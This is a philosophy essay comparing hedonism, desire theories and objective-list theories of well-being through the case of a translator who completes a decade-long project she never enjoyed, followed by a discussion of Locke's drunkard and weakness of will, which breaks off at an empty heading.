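# Pleasure, desire and well-being: the case of the chosen aim that brings no enjoyment

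## What hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories say

Well-being, also called welfare or prudential value, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers have three main accounts of what it consists in. Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for a person in itself. Desire theorists hold that well-being consists in getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whatever their attitude to them. The accounts have much the same implications for many ordinary lives, since most people want knowledge and friends and enjoy having them. Their implications differ when someone chooses an aim after reflection, reaches it, stands by it and never enjoys it.

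### Good for someone

The important word in the definition is "for". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* notes that the serenity of a Vermeer is a good feature of the painting but is not good for the painting. A gift to a development charity may be morally good, and good for the people it reaches, but whether it is good for the giver is a separate question. Likewise, proving a hard theorem may be a splendid achievement, but one can still ask whether it made the mathematician's life go better for her. *Well-Being* also compares giving blood with visiting the dentist. Both are worth doing, but giving blood feels to its author like a small sacrifice, whereas he goes to the dentist for his own good, weighing pain now against pain later.

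In 1903 the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore denied that "good for" someone is a separate notion from "good". He argued that if someone calls pleasure "good for me", she can mean only that the pleasure is good, or that her having it is good. A reply in the encyclopedia is that this leaves out the person whose good it is, which was the point of the phrase. Hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists mostly proceed as if that reply succeeds.

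An intrinsic good is good for a person in itself, while an instrumental good is good for her only because of what it leads to. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) uses wealth as an example. A pay rise helps someone through what she does with the money, so it would do her no good if she could never spend it, save it or give it away. Everyone in the debate can agree about this, but they disagree about which of the things a pay rise leads to are good for her in themselves.

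### Hedonism

Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only intrinsic good, that pain or displeasure is the only intrinsic bad, and that a life goes well to the extent that its pleasure exceeds its pain. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, measured each experience mainly by its intensity and duration. An hour of strong enjoyment therefore counts for more than an hour of mild enjoyment, and two hours count for more than one hour of the same intensity.

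According to hedonism, only a person's experiences count in themselves toward her well-being. In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker describes an amateur detective who spends her last five years investigating a child's disappearance and dies believing, wrongly, that she has solved it. Her pleasures were the same as they would have been if she had been right, so a hedonist has to conclude that the failure did not in itself make her life worse for her.

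The case for hedonism starts from the idea that what is good for me ought to have some link with what seems good to me. Pleasure seems good to nearly everyone, and it is hard to see how something could benefit me if I got no enjoyment from it. Bentham's way of adding up pleasures has an awkward consequence, however. The encyclopedia describes a choice between eighty years of a very fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster with a faint, steady pleasure, lasting as long as you like. If only intensity and duration count, a long enough oyster life must be better. Many people say they would refuse it at any length, though some hedonists accept that it would be better.

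Hedonists also disagree about what pleasure is. One view is that it is a single felt quality, like the taste of coriander or the feeling of nausea. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, rejected this because he could find no quality shared by drinking when very thirsty, hearing music, working out a hard problem, reading a tragic play and knowing that one's child is happy. The objection goes back to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. It is not decisive, because things can differ greatly and still belong to one kind, as colours do.

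On the other view, pleasure is an attitude. In its everyday form, this is being pleased that something is so. A father with a heavy cold can be pleased that his daughter passed her exam without having any pleasant sensation. For Parfit, the attitude is wanting. An experience is pleasant, on his account, if the person wants it while she is having it, and more pleasant the more she wants it. His evidence is that after taking certain drugs, people report that a sensation is the same as before but that they no longer dislike it. We would call such a drug a painkiller, which suggests to Parfit that a pain is bad because the person dislikes it. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, extends the argument by saying that if the dislike explains why a pain is bad, it probably also explains why it is painful.

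A hedonist's verdicts can depend on which account of pleasure she accepts. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be euphoric and confused. He chose the worse state if pleasure is a feeling, but the better one if what counts is how much he wanted the experience, although Parfit advises against extending the word "pleasant" to such an experience. The distinction also affects which aims count as unenjoyed. Someone who feels nothing on reaching a goal may still be pleased that she reached it, and this is a pleasure if pleasure is an attitude.

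### Desire theories

The simplest desire theory is that getting what you want is intrinsically good for you and not getting it is intrinsically bad. Stronger desires count for more. Parfit describes the obvious way to add: give every fulfilled desire a positive number and every unfulfilled one a negative number, let the size of the number depend on the intensity of the desire, and sum. If a person has desires of strength $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and $f_i$ is $+1$ when desire $i$ comes true and $-1$ when it does not, then her well-being is

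$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i s_i .$$

Most desire theorists count only what a person wants for its own sake. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* gives the example of a woman who wants snow in the mountains only for her skiing trip. She has to cancel the trip, and then it snows. It is hard to believe that the snow does her any good.

In desire theories, a desire is satisfied if what the person wanted happens or is true, even if the person never knows about it or feels satisfied. Parfit imagines a parent in exile who tried to give his children a good start and can never have news of them. Their lives go badly, partly because of mistakes he made in bringing them up. Nothing in his experience changes, but he strongly wanted to be a successful parent and was not one, so a desire theorist would say that his life has gone worse.

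A desire theory that counts every desire is too broad. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, strongly wanting him to recover, and never seeing him again. If the stranger recovers, it seems absurd to say that Parfit's own life goes better, so Parfit restricts the theory to desires about one's own life. Heathwood replies in his guide that this restriction excludes too much. When a devoted fan's team wins, the win seems good for her, although her desire is about the team. He thinks the problem still has no accepted solution.

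Adding causes trouble here too. Suppose someone injects you with a drug that gives you, every morning, a very strong desire for another dose. You have a free supply for life, and neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful. By the formula above, each morning makes your life go better, so the person who addicted you has benefited you. Parfit concluded that only "global" desires should count, meaning desires about one's whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. Most people have a global desire not to be an addict. Heathwood doubts that the case is possible, because it requires a person to want something strongly, know that it is happening, go on wanting it while it happens, and get no pleasure from it. If he is right, the same doubt applies to any case in which a person wants to achieve an aim, knows she has achieved it and supposedly does not enjoy it. However,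 he accepts this link between desire and pleasure for only one sense of "desire".

Desires can also rest on ignorance. In Heathwood's example, someone badly wants a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Many desire theorists respond by idealising desire. They hold that what is good for a person is what he would want if he knew, and vividly appreciated, all the relevant facts other than facts about value. But an informed person may want things that are no use to him while he is uninformed. James Griffin, a philosopher at Oxford, pointed out that giving him caviar would do him no good while his palate was untrained, even if he might like it once he was better educated.

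The American philosopher Peter Railton has a version that avoids this. Zhuang's *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* describes it as the view that something is good for a person if a fully rational and fully informed version of that person would want the actual person to desire it. But the idealized version might despise the actual person and wish him harm. If the theorist stipulates that the idealized version wants what is good for the person, the analysis becomes circular. Heathwood prefers to base the theory on actual desires. He argues that eating the pie is good in itself for the man who wants it but bad for him overall, because being ill will frustrate many of his other desires.

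The initial appeal of desire theories comes from a complaint about hedonism. Many people want things other than pleasure, and want them for themselves as well as for others. Hooker's example is wanting to know the truth, even when ignorance would be more pleasant. If someone is perfectly familiar with pleasure and wants other things more, the hedonist has to tell her that she would still be better off with the pleasure. This overrules her about her own life by appeal to a value she has considered and ranked lower. Heathwood finds it plausible that she is better off getting what she prefers. That seems to capture the complaint, though a hedonist can answer that people often misjudge their own good. Economists had a more practical motive, because pleasure is hard to measure and choices are easy to observe. Over the twentieth century, many of them went from treating satisfied preferences as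 a sign of well-being to treating them as well-being itself.

### Railton's requirement

Railton also supplied the best-known general argument for tying well-being to a person's attitudes. In 1986 he wrote that what is intrinsically valuable for someone must connect with what that person would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive if rational and aware. Any other view, he wrote, would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone’s good" (quoted in Hawkins 2019, *Internalism and Prudential Value*).

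Hawkins shows the appeal of the idea with the example of Samia, a newspaper writer. Writing gives her no pleasure and leaves her depressed and drained. She sees no value in it and does it only to make a living. It is very hard to believe that writing is intrinsically good for her as she now is. But Samia neither enjoys writing nor values it, and Hawkins counts either one as a positive response, so a person who gets no pleasure from her work but thinks it important would meet the condition.

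The requirement is weaker than it first looks and does not establish any of the three accounts. Desiring something is an obvious way of finding it attractive, which is why Heathwood lists the requirement among the arguments for desire theories. Hedonists can meet it too, most easily if pleasure is a matter of wanting or liking. Even an objective-list theorist can say that anyone who was rational and aware would be attracted to what is on the list. Fanciullo writes in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* that many philosophers agree that Railton's words express something true, but few agree on how to read them.

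### Objective lists

Hooker defends a list of five goods: pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. He leaves out the appreciation of beauty and, more surprisingly, living a morally good life. Parfit's sample list does include moral goodness, along with developing one's abilities and being a good parent. It also includes things that are bad for people: betrayal, manipulation, slander, deception, the loss of liberty or dignity, and taking pleasure in cruelty. Since pleasure can be on the list, an objective-list theorist may agree with the hedonist that pleasure is good for people and disagree only about whether anything else is.

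Adding up the goods in a life is less straightforward on an objective-list theory than it is for Bentham. More of any listed good makes a life better, other things equal, and Hooker thinks that long and difficult achievements count for more than narrow and easy ones. But the list alone is not enough to work out how much friendship would make up for a given amount of ignorance. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon doubted that any theory could explain how to compare such different goods, because too much depends on context.

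Hooker tests candidates for the list by imagining two lives that are as alike as possible, except that one contains more of the candidate good. For achievement, he judges that the life with more of it is better for the person who lives it. He thinks nothing else, such as the pleasure that success brings, could explain the difference, because obsession with a goal can leave a person with less pleasure and fewer friends, and some people never find out that they succeeded. A hedonist will reject the initial judgement, and the test cannot prove it to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that hedonism and desire theories rest on reflective judgements of the same kind.

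Another argument for objective-list theories is that desire theories may get the order of explanation backwards. Desire theorists hold that deception is bad for people because they do not want to be deceived. It seems at least as natural to say that people want to avoid deception because it is bad for them. Likewise, someone who longs to write a great novel usually thinks that a great novel is worth writing, and would be puzzled to hear that its value for her came from her longing.

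Critics call objective lists élitist because they imply that something can be good for a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. This is a harsher version of Railton's worry. An objective-list theorist can accept the charge but add that a view about what is good for someone gives nobody permission to interfere with her life. Others adopt a hybrid theory, on which something benefits a person only if it is worthwhile and she has a favourable attitude to it, such as enjoyment.

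### Where the division comes from

The three-way division comes from Appendix I of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, a ten-page essay that also suggests a hybrid theory and ends without choosing between the theories. The division became the standard classification, but it has critics. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against it and offers a broader classification.

The categories overlap. If pleasure is a matter of wanting one's experience, hedonism is already partly a theory about desire. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood claims that the best versions of hedonism and the desire theory are the same theory, because pleasure just is the subjective satisfaction of desire.

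Another objection is that the division fails to separate what is good for people from why it is good for them. A hedonist and a desire theorist could agree that only pleasant experiences benefit people, but disagree about why. The hedonist would say that the experiences benefit people because they are pleasant, and the desire theorist would say that they do so because people want them.

Some theories do not clearly belong to any of these three groups. Heathwood's guide mentions theories on which the best life for someone is the one that best realises her values. Their defenders often insist that valuing something is more than desiring it. A person who stands by an aim she does not enjoy plainly values it, but whether she also desires it depends on what a desire is.

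## A translator who finishes the work she chose and does not enjoy it

A woman reads a long epic in a language few people know and, after thinking about it for some months, decides to translate it. The work takes her ten years. The translation is good, and she knows it. She enjoyed neither the work nor the finished book, yet she would spend the ten years the same way again. Did finishing the translation make her life go better for her?

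### What the case excludes

Most real people who resemble her differ in some detail that would make the question too easy. She has no regrets, so nobody can say that she now thinks the choice was a mistake. Unlike Parfit's addict, she was not driven by a craving. She could have stopped in any year, and each year she decided to go on. She had already translated shorter poems and knew how slow the work is. When she says that she would do it again, she is taking into account that she enjoyed none of it.

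She also didn't owe the translation to anyone, and she wanted to translate the poem as something to do with her own life. People sometimes give up some of their own welfare for something else they value, such as knowledge or the welfare of others. Heathwood follows the philosopher Robert Adams in calling the desires behind such sacrifices "idealistic". If the translator had worked for the sake of future readers, her ten years might have been a gift, like the blood donor's, and her success could have been a good thing without being good for her.

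Finally, the translation brought her no pleasure later on. She felt none when she reached the last page, and she has had no happy evenings rereading the book. She is not even pleased that she finished it. She judges that the translation was worth doing, but that judgement does not move her.

People who get something they have wanted for ten years usually feel something, so there may be no one quite like this translator. But a weaker case raises nearly the same problem. If she had felt a little satisfaction, too little to make up for the tedium, a hedonist would still have to say that she could have spent the decade better.

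### A ledger with invented numbers

Suppose she would otherwise have spent her evenings in those years playing cards with friends, and would have enjoyed it. The following numbers are invented only to make the theories disagree. The tedium of translating counts as −10. Her desire to translate the poem has a strength of 50. On an objective list, the achievement is worth 45. The card evenings would have given her 30 in pleasure.

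| Account | Ten years of translating | Ten years of cards |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | −10 | +30 |
| Plain desire theory | 50 − 10 = +40 | 30 − 50 = −20 |
| Objective list | 45 − 10 = +35 | +30 |

A hedonist counts only the tedium and the enjoyment, so for him she would have been better off playing cards, by 40.

In the desire theorist's figures, tedium counts against translating because, while it lasts, the translator wants it to stop. The card evenings count in favour of the other life because she would want them while she was having them. Each of these desires exists only in the life that contains the experience, so each appears in only one column. The desire to translate the poem appears in both, assuming she would still have wanted to do it while she played cards. The plain desire theory's formula counts a frustrated desire as a loss, and this one is a loss of 50 in the card-playing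 life.

Not every desire theorist would count that as a loss. Fanciullo's *Desire, Aversion, and Welfare* discusses a recent version of the desire theory on which the only thing intrinsically bad for a person is getting what she is averse to. Missing something she wants is then merely the absence of a good. The tedium still subtracts 10, but the life of cards rises from −20 to +30, and the lead of translating falls from 60 to 10. Translating now comes out ahead only if her desire to do it has a strength above 40, rather than above 20 as when frustration counted as a loss.

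Fanciullo rejects this version, arguing that it leads to an infinite regress. Disappointment seems bad for us, and on this version it can be bad only if we are averse to it. But when we know we are getting something we are averse to, we typically feel anxious. That anxiety is also bad for us, so we would need a further aversion to explain why, and so on. If the argument works, it seems to apply to the translator's tedium too, and a desire theorist would need another explanation of the −10.

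For the objective-list theorist, translating comes out ahead by only 5. If the achievement were worth less than 40, playing cards would come out ahead, even with no change in the woman's attitudes. The result therefore depends heavily on how one compares a decade's project with many small pleasures, and setting the achievement's value at 45 assumes an answer. Dorsey, in *First steps in an axiology of goals*, treats this comparison as one of the main problems for anyone who thinks that achieving goals is the primary element of welfare. Someone who thinks that no number of card evenings could match a serious achievement would reject this kind of addition altogether.

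### Three claims that cannot all be true

The disagreement can also be stated without numbers. Each of these claims has some appeal:

- Reaching an aim that one has chosen on reflection is intrinsically good for the person who chose it.
- Nothing is intrinsically good for a person unless she enjoys it.
- The translator reached an aim that she had chosen on reflection, and enjoyed no part of it.

They are inconsistent, so every account of well-being has to give up at least one of them.

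Hedonists deny that reaching a chosen aim is intrinsically good for the chooser. John Locke, who called things good only in relation to pleasure and pain, would agree. For hedonists, the translator's success, like the failure of Hooker's detective, makes no difference in itself. The difficulty with this view is that it implies finishing the poem did no more for her, in itself, than giving up after the first canto would have done. A hybrid theorist who requires enjoyment has to accept the same conclusion, even if he thinks the translation splendid. If he instead accepts endorsement as a favourable attitude, he can say that she benefited.

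Desire theorists do not require enjoyment, so they have to say that the translator gained something she cannot feel. They can add that the gain is not alien to her, since she wanted it for ten years. A more serious worry is that their theory seems to make every choice benefit the person who makes it. If getting what they want is good for people, and people do what they most want, it is hard to see how anyone could sacrifice their own good. Heathwood replies in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* that even the simplest desire theory leaves room for self-sacrifice if it takes the right form. One such form adds up desires over a whole life, because what someone most wants on the day she chooses may frustrate many of her later desires. The translator is not an example, because she went on wanting to finish.

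Objective-list theorists also think that a person can benefit without enjoyment, but they deny that reaching a chosen aim is always a benefit. They think the translator gained because a good translation of a long poem is a significant achievement, and that her choosing the aim and standing by it matter much less than she might suppose. If she had given the same ten years, after the same reflection, to something pointless, they would say that she had gained nothing by succeeding.

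One could also deny that the case is as described, just as Heathwood doubts that Parfit's addict is possible. On this reply, either the translator enjoyed something or she did not really want to translate the poem. On Heathwood's own restricted version of the desire theory, in *Which Desires are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2017), the answer depends on whether the work ever genuinely appealed to her or she was merely disposed to do it.

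### Keller on achieving goals

Keller (2004) gives the most direct defence of the idea that achieving your goals is good for you. He argues that achieving a goal always makes you better off in one respect, even if the goal is crazy, irrational, immoral or self-destructive, and he calls this the Unrestricted View. T. M. Scanlon holds a restricted version, on which only rational goals count. A hedonist holds what Keller calls the Instrumental View, that achieving a goal is good for you only if what you aimed at would have been good for you anyway. On this view, achieving the goal of living happily is good for you, because a happy life is pleasant.

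Eating a bowlful of gravel does not pass this test, and Keller agrees that someone with that goal would be better off not achieving it. He holds that achieving it would make her better off in one respect, but not on the whole. With invented numbers, achieving the goal might add 5 to her well-being, while the damage to her teeth and stomach might subtract 100. This makes his view consistent with common sense about gravel, but it does not show that achieving the goal brings any gain, since a hedonist reaches the same overall verdict from the damage alone. A harmless and pointless goal, such as counting blades of grass, is a better example because no harm obscures whether achieving it brings a gain.

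In this debate, a goal is narrower than a desire. Portmore (2007) explains in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice* that to have a goal, you must intend to bring something about through your own efforts. You can want an immortal soul, but you cannot make having one your goal unless you think you can do something about it. You achieve a goal only if your efforts helped bring it about. Portmore imagines starting a company to get rich, going bankrupt, and then inheriting millions from an uncle. You would have the wealth you wanted, but you would not have achieved your goal of getting rich.

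The difference would matter if the translator had wanted only that the poem exist in English, and a stranger had published a version first. The plain desire theorist would still credit her with the full 50, because her desire would have come true, but on Keller's view she would have achieved nothing. In the actual case, both views imply that she benefited. Keller also counts pleasure as part of welfare, so he can agree with the hedonist that not enjoying the work was a loss to her.

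Keller thinks that an achievement contributes more to a person's welfare the more productive effort she put into it, so the translator's ten years of work would make finishing the poem worth a good deal to her. Portmore agrees that a person's investment in a goal matters, but he measures it by what she has sacrificed. He begins with three men who want the same thing equally badly and must press a button on a TV remote to get it. Abe has to press it once. Bert has to press it for an hour a day for a year. Carl has to do the same as Bert with a stiffer button, and gets twice as many minor aches and pains. Pressing a button takes no skill, but Portmore judges that Bert has more to gain from success than Abe, and Carl more than Bert. He concludes that it is good for people in itself when their past sacrifices turn out not to have been in vain.

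If so, the tedium and the lost card evenings were bad for the translator, as the hedonist says, but they also make it more important for her that she finished. Her life would have contained more pleasure if she had loved every hour, but finishing would have redeemed less. It is hard to be sure, however, what explains the intuition that Carl has more at stake. People dislike seeing effort go to waste, and they often finish dull books and bad meals for that reason alone, to no one's benefit. The intuition may only reflect this dislike, felt on Carl's behalf.

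### Her life as a whole

Parfit's suggestion that only global desires count fits the translator better than it fits most people. Her wish to spend a decade on the poem is plainly global, while her wish for a tedious afternoon to end is not. If none of her global desires concerns tedium or cards, those entries no longer count, and translating scores +50 against −50. In *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, Raibley (2013) defends the related view that it is good for a person to realise goals, activities and relationships with which she strongly and stably identifies. The translator seems to meet this condition. But he notes the objection that people's values can fail to match their emotional needs, which fairly describes her ten years, and he revises the approach partly to deal with such objections.

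Life-satisfaction theories lead to a similar verdict, because they hold that well-being consists in a person's own judgement of how her life is going overall. Social scientists usually measure this by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives nowadays, on a scale from 0 to 10. The translator might answer 9, although a record of her mood through the day would look dismal.

In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Plant describes a case similar to the translator's. A painter is poor, keeps being rejected and is miserable. He would be happier as an accountant, but he firmly judges that his life goes better if he keeps painting. It seems odd to tell him that becoming an accountant would be better for him. Plant uses the example to show the appeal of what he calls subjectivism, the view that each person decides what makes her own life go well. Hedonism is not subjectivist in this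 sense, because it implies that pleasure benefits the painter whatever he thinks of it. Desire theories that count every desire are not subjectivist either, because they imply that Parfit's addict is better off even if she protests that she is not.

Plant argues that life-satisfaction theories and the global desire theory are probably the same view, because he sees no way for someone to judge how her life is going overall except by comparing it with how she wants it to go overall. The philosopher Dan Haybron has suggested that the theories differ because a desire is satisfied when the world is as you want it to be, whereas life satisfaction involves thinking that it is. Plant answers that each theory has some versions that require the world to be as the person wants and others that require only that she think it is. Some desire theorists require only that a person believe she is getting what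 she wants, and L. W. Sumner, the leading defender of life-satisfaction theories, denies that someone is doing well if she is content only because she does not know that her partner is unfaithful.

He then rejects the view under both names. Suppose you want your life to go as well as possible. If your judgement settles the matter, you need only judge that it is going perfectly. Plant calls this automaximisation. Sumner would require the judgement to be informed and free from manipulation, but you could meet those conditions and still choose any true fact as your reason, such as that two is a prime number. The translator could then have spent those ten years playing cards and judged that her life was going as well as a life could.

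This objection seems to me stronger against the judgement theory than against the desire theory, which is some reason to doubt the claim that the two are the same.

Someone who has wanted for years to translate a poem usually cannot just decide to stop wanting to, and while the desire lasts, her life of cards frustrates it. Plant could reply that a person who can change her desires at will need only be possible, because he is asking whether the theory is true, not whether people would abuse it.

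His other objection is that a dog cannot form a view about its life as a whole, so on either theory nothing could be good or bad for it, and setting it on fire would not reduce its well-being. Saying that well-being consists in happiness for dogs and life satisfaction for people would imply that, somewhere in human ancestry, a parent and child differed only slightly in their mental abilities yet had entirely different kinds of well-being. Plant thinks we should reject subjectivism, and he is sympathetic to hedonism.

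### The hedonist's reply

A hedonist need not call the translator foolish, because aiming directly at pleasure may be a bad idea. Henry Sidgwick called this the paradox of hedonism: people who pursue only their own pleasure tend to get less of it. John Stuart Mill, who thought he had learned this from his own depression, wrote, "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so."

In *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism*, Dietz (2021) traces the classic explanation of the paradox to Joseph Butler, writing in 1726. Butler thought pleasure is closely connected with satisfying desires, so to enjoy hiking or films, you have to want something from them besides pleasure. A person who wanted only pleasure would have no other desires to satisfy, and so nothing to take pleasure in.

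It can therefore be wise, even by a hedonist's standards, to take up a demanding project and care about it for its own sake. Suppose that when the translator began, she had a 75% chance of coming to love the work, for a total of +60, and a 25% chance of the −10 she actually got. The expected value was 0.75 × 60 − 0.25 × 10 = 42.5, more than the 30 from cards, so her choice was reasonable even though it turned out badly for her.

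Butler's explanation raises a difficulty for the hedonist. If pleasure comes from satisfying desires for things other than pleasure, the translator should have had plenty, because she had a strong desire of this kind and satisfied it. The hedonist can say that such desires are necessary for pleasure but do not guarantee it, though he then needs to explain what was missing.

Dietz thinks the paradox also gives us a reason to doubt hedonism, at least when it is combined with the claim that only well-being is worth wanting for its own sake. A rational person who believed both claims would not want to translate a poem for its own sake, because she would not think it desirable in itself. She would want only pleasure for its own sake, and so would miss much of it. Dietz suggests that, other things equal, we should reject a theory of value if accepting it would largely prevent rational people from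 getting what is worth having according to the theory.

A hedonist can answer that a theory may be true even if believing it is bad for you. Or he can say that a rational person can want something for itself while believing that only pleasure is desirable. Either answer would let him keep his account of the translator's choice. Dietz points out that desire theorists face a similar problem, because someone who wanted only that her desires be satisfied would have no other desires to satisfy. He thinks that sophisticated versions of both theories can avoid the problem.

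None of this explains why she would choose the same ten years again. Someone who loses a sensible bet can say it was sensible, but he would not place it again knowing he would lose. The translator knows how things turned out and would still translate the poem. The hedonist's best answer is that she thinks the translation was worth making, as a blood donor thinks giving blood was worth the trouble, and is no longer judging what was good for her. She may be right that it was worth making. But if she insists that it also made her own life go better, the hedonist has to say she is mistaken.

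## Locke's drunkard and the taste for cheese or lobsters

A hedonist who tells the translator that she is mistaken about her own good should be able to explain how someone so careful could make that mistake. Locke, in *An essay concerning human understanding*, tried to explain how people who all want to be happy come to choose things that make them miserable. He does this in Book II, chapter xxi, which he revised extensively for the second edition of 1694. Section numbers below follow the online IntraText edition. In Peter Nidditch's edition, which scholars usually cite, they are one lower from section 39 and two lower from section 59.

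### A man who knows better

The drunkard in section 35 sees that his health is failing and his money is running out. He admits that what he is losing is worth far more than a glass of wine and some idle talk. Between bouts he resolves to stop. But at the usual hour he misses his companions and wants a drink, and he goes to the tavern promising himself that this is the last time. Locke applies to him Ovid's line for Medea, who sees and approves the better course but follows the worse. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will.

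Locke's account in the first edition, of 1690, did not allow for such a man. Willing something meant preferring it, and only the greater good determined what a person preferred. Leisinger (2020), in *Locke's Diagnosis of Akrasia*, infers that on this account nobody could ever will anything against his own judgement of the greater good. A man who went to the tavern must have thought, at least as he set out, that he would be better off there. Moauro and Rickless (2019), in *Does Locke Have an Akrasia Problem?*, quote a letter in which Locke's friend William Molyneux complained that this made every sin a failure of understanding. Molyneux wrote that, on such a view, a man would be damned "because he understands no better than he does".

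Locke told readers of the second edition that nearly all his changes only confirmed or clarified what he had written before. The exception was this chapter, because he had changed his mind about what finally determines the will. Besides the drunkard, he used the example of heaven (section 38). Many people believe that infinite, eternal joy is possible. If the greatest good in view determined the will, they would pursue nothing else, but in fact they spend most of their time on money, honours and smaller things. A poor man may also agree that comfort is better than poverty and do nothing about it, because he is content as he is.

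Glauser (2014) argues that the change was smaller than it looks, because Locke weakened the connection between judging and willing but did not remove it. Glauser also finds it unclear how seriously Locke took Molyneux's objection. Locke already thought that people have a duty to judge by all the probabilities available to them, so he could have answered that the damned are at fault for judging carelessly.

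### From pleasure to action

In the new account, things are good only because they tend to produce pleasure or reduce pain, and happiness, in its full extent, is the greatest pleasure we are capable of (sections 42 and 43). Everyone wants to be happy, but people do not want every good thing they know about. In section 44, Locke compares a scholar with an epicure. Each admits that the other's pleasures are real but does not count them as part of his own happiness, so he does not want them. An absent good moves someone only when he judges it to be a necessary part of his happiness. Locke adds that we would otherwise be infinitely miserable, since there is no end to the pleasures we lack.

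Once a person makes that judgement, he begins to desire the thing. Locke holds that desire is a kind of discomfort, which he calls "uneasiness", and that we are in pain for an absent good exactly as much as we desire it. Bodily pain also produces desire, but more directly. Anyone in pain wants to be rid of it, as strongly as it hurts, whether or not he has thought about his happiness in general.

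At any moment a person has several of these uneasinesses, and the most pressing one that he thinks he can remove usually moves his will (section 41). Locke gives two reasons why uneasiness moves the will and the bare prospect of a good does not. One is that people cannot be happy while something is hurting them, so removing the pain is the first step towards happiness. The other is that uneasiness is present and so can act on a person, whereas an absent good cannot. For example, hunger brings the scholar to the dinner table, and the wish to impress his mistress makes the epicure open his books.

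Locke separates the will from desire. In his example, someone he cannot refuse asks him to persuade a third person of something, and he wills the speech while hoping that it fails. Still, he thinks the will seldom orders an action without some desire behind it, and here the desire is presumably to oblige the person who asked.

Locke wrote that the strongest uneasiness only "usually" wins, because people can also stop and think. In sections 48 and 53 he describes a power to suspend a desire, which means not acting on it while one examines whether its object would really contribute to one's happiness. He thought that human liberty depended on this power. A man on the rack or in a rage may be unable to use it. When he can use it, he can also think about a distant good. If he does so for long enough and often enough, he begins to want that good, and this new desire can then compete with his others.

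Suppose the drunkard values his health at 100 and an evening at the tavern at 10, but his desire for sobriety has a strength of only 5. In the morning he has no thirst, so the desire for sobriety is his strongest, and he resolves to stay sober. By evening his thirst is a pain of 8, which brings a desire of 8 to relieve it, so he goes to the tavern. He still values his health at 100 and the evening at 10. If he had spent the afternoon thinking hard about his health, he might have raised his desire for sobriety to 9 and stayed at home.

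It is less clear what would have made the drunkard suspend his desire. If nothing moves a person to suspend a desire, then uneasiness does not determine every act of will. If a desire for happiness moves him, then the drunkard's failure to stop and think shows that this desire was too weak that afternoon, and it is unclear in what sense he could have done otherwise. Rickless (2023), in *Locke on Free Will and Epistemic Responsibility*, raises a related worry that irrationality can also affect the examination itself. A thirsty man is not an impartial judge of whether drink is good for him, even if he pauses to consider it. Rickless thinks that Locke could escape the problem only by denying fairly obvious facts or by giving up his account of how the will is determined.

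### Does desire follow judgement?

Locke also writes as though judgement always decides what we do. In section 49 he claims that an intelligent being's own judgement of what is best for him to do necessarily determines what he wills. According to Moauro and Rickless, he added this only in the fifth edition. In section 64 he writes that nobody would put a bitter ingredient into his own drink except through a wrong judgement. And since we desire only what we judge to be part of our happiness, judgement seems to control even the uneasiness that was supposed to explain the drunkard's behaviour.

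Glauser deals with this by separating the judgement that something is very good from the judgement that one needs it to be happy. On this reading, the drunkard thinks sobriety is the greater good but does not count it as part of his happiness, so he has no desire for it to compete with his thirst. Moauro and Rickless reply that he plainly does desire sobriety, since he keeps resolving to stop drinking. They propose that he judges both that he needs a drink to be happy now and that he needs to be sober to be happy later. On their account, only judgements about present happiness move the will directly. To act for the sake of the future, a person has to come to enjoy the steps that lead there, mostly through habit.

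Leisinger objects that both of the drunkard's judgements would then be true, so the drunkard would be making no mistake. He also thinks the theory makes people absurdly short-sighted. Someone can book a massage for tomorrow because they look forward to it, without enjoying the phone call. On Leisinger's own reading, the drunkard correctly judges that sobriety is the greater good but wrongly judges that relief from thirst matters more to his happiness. Leisinger attributes the second judgement to biases such as a tendency to put removing pain ahead of gaining pleasure.

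In their reply, *Locke's Diagnosis of Akrasia Revisited*, Rickless and Moauro (2024) accept the point about the massage. They now think that a judgement about future happiness can produce a desire directly, but that this desire may be much weaker than the good seems to warrant, whereas a desire to escape a present pain is always as strong as the pain. They reject Leisinger's account of the drunkard because it has the drunkard knowingly contradict himself. Locke defines good in terms of pleasure and holds that happiness consists of pleasure, so a man who understood the words could hardly think that sobriety would bring him more good but less happiness.

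They also point out that the drunkard is easy to confuse with another man, who goes to the tavern because he sincerely but wrongly expects no ill effects. Better information might keep that man at home, but the drunkard already has it.

The revised reading seems the best of these. It explains why the drunkard makes resolutions and why they fail. It also allows that desire follows judgement in one sense, since a person will not want an absent good at all unless he judges it to be part of his happiness. But the drunkard's case shows that the strength of a desire need not match the value he puts on its object. Rickless and Moauro admit that Locke has little to offer on why the two differ. He observes only that a future good is absent, so no present feeling fixes how much we must want it.

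On the claim in section 49, Moauro and Rickless suggest that the judgement which always determines the will is only a practical one about what to do next, and that it reflects whichever desires are strongest at the time. They cite a letter that supports this, in which Locke told the Dutch theologian Philip van Limborch that the last judgement before an act may come from careful deliberation or from a sudden impulse, and that it determines the will in either case. In this sense even the drunkard acts on his judgement when he goes to the tavern.

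### Wine, sore eyes and lobsters

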